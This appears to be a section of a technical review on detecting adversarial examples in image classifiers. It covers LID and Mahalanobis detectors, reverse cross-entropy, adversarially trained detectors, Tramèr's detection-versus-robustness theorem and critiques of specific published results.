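The strength of the attacks also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Eydenberg and colleagues list ε = 1 for the gradient sign method, but an L2 size of 1.66 means a change of only about 0.03 per value. If this is in normalized units with a standard deviation of 0.25, each pixel value changed by only 0.0075, or about 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. A Carlini–Wagner distance of 8.59, spread evenly over the image, would change each pixel value by 40/255 if it was measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only about 10/255 if it was measured in normalized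 units.

The attack settings do not resolve this. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), which introduced the library, describes a gradient sign attack that searches for the smallest step that works, but the constant size of 1.66 shows that the Sandia attack used a fixed step. For the Basic Iterative Method, the study lists ε = 0.2. This is probably not the budget, because it matches Foolbox's documented default step size, which is expressed as a fraction of the budget. The perturbations' mean L2 sizes, between 1.50 and 1.64, suggest that the budget was again about 0.03.

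The detectors may have been unstable partly because the gradient sign attack was weak. On the large network without the penalty, the LID detector's AUROC on this attack was about 0.72, compared with 0.824 in Ma and colleagues' study. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.683, compared with 0.999 in the paper that introduced it. Eydenberg and colleagues suspect that their perturbations were too small. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that compares detectors experimentally, also found LID ineffective against very small perturbations. A detector trained on such perturbations has little signal to learn its weights from, so the results for detectors trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack are more trustworthy.

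### Replications and related evidence

No replication of the Sandia experiment appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019), which tested two other detectors before and after adversarial training of the classifier. The training improved detection, especially of gradient sign perturbations, whereas the Jacobian penalty made gradient sign perturbations harder for LID to detect on the small network. But the classifier had trained on these perturbations, so the improvement may be specific to that attack. The paper attributes poorer results on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations to a slight loss of clean accuracy.

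The experiment would still be worth repeating because LID and Mahalanobis detectors remain in use as baselines. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) discusses both in its CIFAR-10 tests, which use gradient sign, iterative, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks. A replication could use the same four attacks, train several networks at each λ, report distances in pixel units, and test every detector on the same images. It should also separate successful attacks from failed ones before computing AUROC.

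The attackers in the Sandia study had full access to the classifier and knew that a detector existed, but not which one, so the study did not test an attacker informed about the detector. The high-confidence attack was a generic attempt to evade detection. Even attackers who know nothing about a detector can sometimes evade it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that LID failed to detect high-confidence perturbations made without taking LID into account.

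An attacker who knows about a detector may need a larger perturbation to evade it. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) tested a detector that flags CIFAR-10 images where the network's gradient is unusually large. A Carlini–Wagner attack with an added penalty for being detected evaded it 78% of the time, but the median distance from the original image rose from 0.31 to 0.81. In this test, the larger perturbations were the ones that escaped detection, because the attacker had chosen their direction to avoid it.

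## Training for detection, and attackers who know the detector

In the Sandia experiment, any gain in detection was a side effect of a penalty meant to make the classifier robust. Training can also target detection directly, either by arranging the classifier's activations so that attacks are easier to detect or by training the detector on perturbed inputs. The hardest test for these methods is an informed attacker, who knows the detector and looks for perturbations that fool both it and the classifier. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors that work well against standard attacks often fail against informed attackers.

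### Reverse cross-entropy

If the first of three classes is correct, ordinary cross-entropy gives the outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.98, 0.019, 0.001) the same loss, 0.02. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, designed a loss that favours the first output, in which the wrong classes are equally likely. Their reverse cross-entropy is

−(1/(C − 1)) Σ over i ≠ y of log p_i

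where C is the number of classes, y the true class and p_i the probability of class i. Minimizing it pushes the true class's probability towards zero and makes the others equal, so the network learns to rank the true class last. After training, changing the sign of every logit puts the true class first.

Changing the signs of the logits replaces each probability with its reciprocal, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. The output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) therefore comes from (0.005, 0.497, 0.497), which has a reverse cross-entropy of 0.70, close to the minimum of 0.69. The output (0.98, 0.019, 0.001) comes from (0.001, 0.050, 0.949), which has a reverse cross-entropy of 1.52.

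Label smoothing, a common regularizer, also makes the wrong classes' probabilities more equal, but its ideal output gives the true class a probability below 1. Reverse cross-entropy avoids this bias. Pang and colleagues prove that if the probabilities before the sign change are within a small α of their targets, the final probabilities are within α(C − 1)² of the correct values of 0 and 1. The probabilities of any two wrong classes then differ by at most 2α²(C − 1)². With C = 10 classes and α = 0.0001, these limits are about 0.008 and 0.000002.

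The loss also changes the activations in the last hidden layer. The logits are linear functions of these activations, so requiring equal logits for the wrong classes confines each class's activations to a flat set with fewer dimensions than the layer. With three classes and two hidden units, this set is a line through the middle of the class's region. Training draws clean images towards the line, but the shortest route across the decision boundary leads away from it. Pang and colleagues detect this by flagging inputs with a low kernel density, which is the average of exp(−d²/σ²) over the training images of the predicted class, where d is the distance between the activations of the input and the training image, and σ sets the scale.

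An informed attacker can avoid the empty areas by taking a longer route. Suppose the centres of ten classes are all equally far apart, with the boundaries midway between them. Moving from one centre along its flat set to the point where all ten regions meet, and where the network gives each class a probability of 10%, covers 1.34 times the shortest distance to the boundary. Moving to another class's centre, where the activations look normal, covers twice the shortest distance. Evading the detector therefore at most doubles the distance in this layer, though the change in the pixels could grow by more or less.

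Pang and colleagues report better results with their loss than with ordinary cross-entropy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including against attackers who knew the detector. Those attackers had to add clearly visible noise, which helps the defender only if someone looks at the images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the loss also made the classifier more robust.

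### Adversarially trained detectors

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each class. When the classifier predicts class k, detector k accepts or rejects the input. An attacker who wants an image of another class to be labelled k must therefore make detector k accept it. Each detector trains on clean images of its own class and on images of the other classes, perturbed by projected gradient descent to make the detector accept them.

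A second version needs no separate classifier. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the input if that score is too low.

Yin and colleagues attacked the classifier alone, the detectors alone, and both together. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the first version of the defense caught every attack on the classifier alone, but the joint attack succeeded more often. The first joint attack they tried, taken from earlier work, tended to get stuck, with the label switching back and forth while the detector kept rejecting the image. A simpler attack worked better. It changes the label first and then raises the detector's score, going back to changing the label whenever it reverts.

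On CIFAR-10, the detectors for the first two classes had AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.95 under direct attack with a budget of 8/255. Increasing the attack from 20 to 500 steps changed these values by less than 0.01, so the attack probably did not fail for lack of steps. These results show resistance to the attacks tried but do not certify robustness, although Yin and colleagues describe their method as giving a performance guarantee.

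They also measured how large perturbations must be for the detector to accept all of them when its threshold is set to accept 95% of clean images. The mean L2 distance was 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.1 for the best earlier detector, and 5.65 on MNIST, compared with 3.68.

The advantage over an adversarially trained classifier depended on the data set. On MNIST, the classifier from Mądry and colleagues misclassified 94.1% of images at a budget of 0.4, above the 0.3 used in its training, whereas the second version stayed partly robust. On CIFAR-10, the two had similar error rates under attack. Combining the detectors with an ordinary classifier could preserve its high accuracy on clean images, but this made the error rate under attack much higher.

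### Comparing an ordinary classifier with a robust one

If an attack fools an ordinary classifier but not a robust one, the disagreement between them reveals the attack. Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, trained a detector on the combined logits of two such classifiers, both ResNet-18 networks. The robust one uses a secret key to shuffle the pixels within each block of the image before classifying it. Its robustness comes from this keyed shuffling, without a smoothness penalty or adversarial training.

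| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier | Detector's AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 91.6% | – | – |
| Gradient sign | 55.7% | 81.2% | 0.805 | 0.994 |
| Projected gradient | 10.0% | 88.2% | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10.0% | 91.1% | 0.952 | 0.727 |
| Saliency map | 10.4% | 74.3% | 0.952 | 0.921 |

Osakabe and colleagues do not state which network they attacked, but the accuracies suggest it was the ordinary one. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations hardly affected the robust classifier. Under projected gradient descent at 8/255, its accuracy was 88.2%, which would be far above the current RobustBench record of 73.7% if the attack had targeted that classifier.

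High detection rates are easy to achieve against such attacks. Under projected gradient descent, the robust classifier is right and the ordinary one wrong on at least 88.2 − 10.0 = 78.2% of images, so flagging every disagreement between the two would catch at least 78% of the attacks. It would flag at most 4.8 + 8.4 = 13.2% of clean images, because the two can disagree only when at least one is wrong. An informed attacker would instead try to make both networks predict the same wrong class, which the study did not test.

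### Regularized adversarial training in *Informatica*

A study in the journal *Informatica* combines adversarial training with explicit penalties and claims that one of the combinations helps detection. Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, fine-tuned six convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three methods:

- The weight method adds the loss on attacked images and 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights to the ordinary loss.
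- The gradient method replaces the weight penalty with the squared input gradient at the attacked image.
- The ensemble method trains on four attacks at once, with a small penalty on the weights or the gradient.

The L-infinity budget for the fixed-budget attacks was 0.1, or about 26/255, more than three times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Method | Clean | Gradient sign | Projected gradient | Basic Iterative | Carlini–Wagner |
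|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 87.8% | 18.4% | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Ensemble | 83.8% | 41.6% | 83.8% | 21.3% | 68.8% |

Pham and colleagues emphasize that the weight method reduced the accuracy drop under projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 from 65.93% to 0% on another network, MobileNetV2. The 0% drop probably means that the attack failed. The Basic Iterative Method is nearly the same attack without the random start, and with the same budget and step size it reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy to 3.4%. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation because it would have hindered both attacks. A fault in the attack's settings or code is more likely, since projected gradient descent also failed completely against an undefended network, AlexNet on MNIST, where the Basic Iterative Method reduced accuracy from 100% to 29.7%.

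The zero drops in accuracy under the gradient method have a different cause. Five of the six networks scored exactly 9.38% on CIFAR-10, both on clean images and under every attack, so they probably gave every image the same label, and no attack can reduce the accuracy of a network that does this. The sixth, DenseNet121, had 75.0% clean accuracy, which fell to 8.8% under the Basic Iterative Method.

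Pham and colleagues suggest that the gradient method helps detection because its networks make low-confidence predictions on perturbed images. But they built no detector and reported no detection rates or confidence values, so the study provides no evidence that the penalty makes attacks easier to detect.

Even the accuracies are uncertain. The figures for the three methods are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests that they come from 320 test images rather than the 10,000 the paper describes. The paper also reports 91.5% accuracy for the weight method under the Carlini–Wagner attack in a comparison with other defenses, but 0% for the same network in its detailed results.

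### Turning a detector into a classifier

A theorem helps to judge which detection claims are plausible. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) considers a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust with detection on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given a possibly perturbed input x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

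1. Run the original system on x̂. If it accepts the input, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂, and the system rejects x̂. The search will always find an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one. It may find a different one, x′, but by the triangle inequality x′ is within ε of x, where the system gives only correct labels or rejections. The system accepted x′, so its label is correct.

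For example, suppose the only clean inputs are 0, with label A, and 4, with label B. A system that accepts only inputs within 0.5 of a clean one is robust with detection at ε = 3.4, because an attacker starting from 0 must reach 3.5 to get the label B. If the attacker moves 0 to 1.7, the system rejects the input. The search then covers 0 to 3.4, where every accepted input has the label A. A classifier that cannot reject inputs cannot be robust beyond a distance of 2 here, because attacks from both sides can reach the midpoint.

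The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a system that is robust with detection at ε. The system rejects an input if the classifier assigns a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. It also rejects clean inputs close to the decision boundary, so its clean accuracy can fall to the original classifier's adversarial accuracy.

Both constructions may be far too slow to run, because exhaustively searching a deep network's input space is intractable, but neither needs more training data. Robustness seems to depend more on data than on computing power, so a detector that implied a much more robust classifier from the same data would be a major breakthrough.

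### Checking detection claims

To apply the theorem to published results, Tramèr adds up the classifier's clean error, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks it misses. Subtracting the sum from 100% gives a lower bound on the claimed accuracy with detection. The check compares this with the best known classifier's adversarial accuracy at half the budget:

| Detector | Claimed budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
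|---|---|---|---|
| LID, MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Yin and colleagues (2020 version), CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |

Tramèr examined 14 detection methods and found that the claims for 12 of them implied that a classifier far more robust than any known at the time existed. Most of the original studies had tested only fixed attacks, which can miss the perturbations that defeat a detector.

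The results of Osakabe and colleagues also fail this check. Their detector was 99.9% accurate under projected gradient descent on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so its two error rates add up to 0.2%. The ordinary classifier's clean error was 4.8%, so the accuracy with detection would be at least 95% at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% accuracy at 4/255.

These comparison values date from 2022, and those for CIFAR-10 come from a network trained without external data. They need updating as classifiers improve. The current RobustBench record is 73.7% at 8/255, so a claim of much more than 74% with detection at 16/255 would deserve extra scrutiny. A claim that fails the check may still be true, but it implies a breakthrough in classification as well.

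The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- A detector can catch particular attacks, or attackers who do not know about it, without being robust in Tramèr's sense. A high AUROC against standard attacks therefore does not contradict the theorem.
- A fast detector may exist even where every equally robust classifier is slow.
- The theorem needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks such as adversarial patches, whose size is usually the number of adjacent pixels they change.

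### Can regularization and detection do better together?

The theorem limits how much protection a detector can add to a regularized classifier. At a budget of ε, the two together cannot be more accurate than the best possible classifier at ε/2, however slow that classifier is. The network in Tramèr's comparison had 79% adversarial accuracy at 4/255 and 85% at 2/255. If no classifier could exceed 85% at 2/255 with the same data, adding a detector to this network could raise its accuracy at 4/255 by at most 6 points.

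Certified results are consistent with a modest gain from detection. Tramèr cites a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with 39% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified system with detection reached 37% at 8/255, which is 4 points higher than the classifier at 8/255 and 2 points lower than the classifier at 4/255.

Detection cannot remove a genuine conflict between accuracy and robustness either. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy at a budget of 0.06. By the theorem, a system with detection and the same clean accuracy has at most 19% at 0.12. (Tramèr's paper halves the budget in this argument, but the theorem requires doubling it.)

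No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a classifier's regularization and then attacked the classifier and its detector together. Some recent studies do test detectors against attackers who know how they work. The attack in *USAD* (2026), for example, raises the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic that the detector uses. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) also studies informed attacks, on a detector based on the hypothesis that adversarial perturbations grow sharply across a few consecutive layers. A penalty that limits how much each layer can amplify a perturbation might reduce this growth, so such a detector could do worse on a regularized network than on an ordinary one.

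*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) is the closest joint test, although it regularizes its classifier only with ordinary weight decay. It keeps the classifier fixed and adversarially trains a copy, the verifier, on images that fool both models. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's predicted class.

Under a joint attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.79 and missed 57% of the perturbations that fooled the classifier. Results on SVHN and on STL-10, another image data set, were similar. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector directly, it missed every perturbation on CIFAR-10. Their own method depended almost entirely on adversarial training. In one comparison, removing that training lowered the verifier's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.01.

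An adversarially trained classifier offers roughly the same protection without a detector. The standard network from Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 56% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at the same budget, and the best current network misclassifies 26%. The comparison is approximate because the networks, training data and attacks differ. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also aimed each attack at one preselected wrong class, so an attacker free to choose any wrong class might do better.

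The system's clean accuracy is also similar to that of the standard adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The unchanged classifier labels 93.4% of clean images correctly, but the verifier rejects 5.6% of clean images. If these rejections count as errors, clean accuracy could be as low as 87.9%, compared with 87.1% for the adversarially trained network.

The verifier offered little protection against perturbations bounded in a different norm from those used in training. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a Carlini–Wagner-style attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, 96% of the successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 got past it. The training perturbations were also smaller. They were limited to 8/255 per value, which kept their L2 length to at most 1.74, so the change of norm may not be the only cause.
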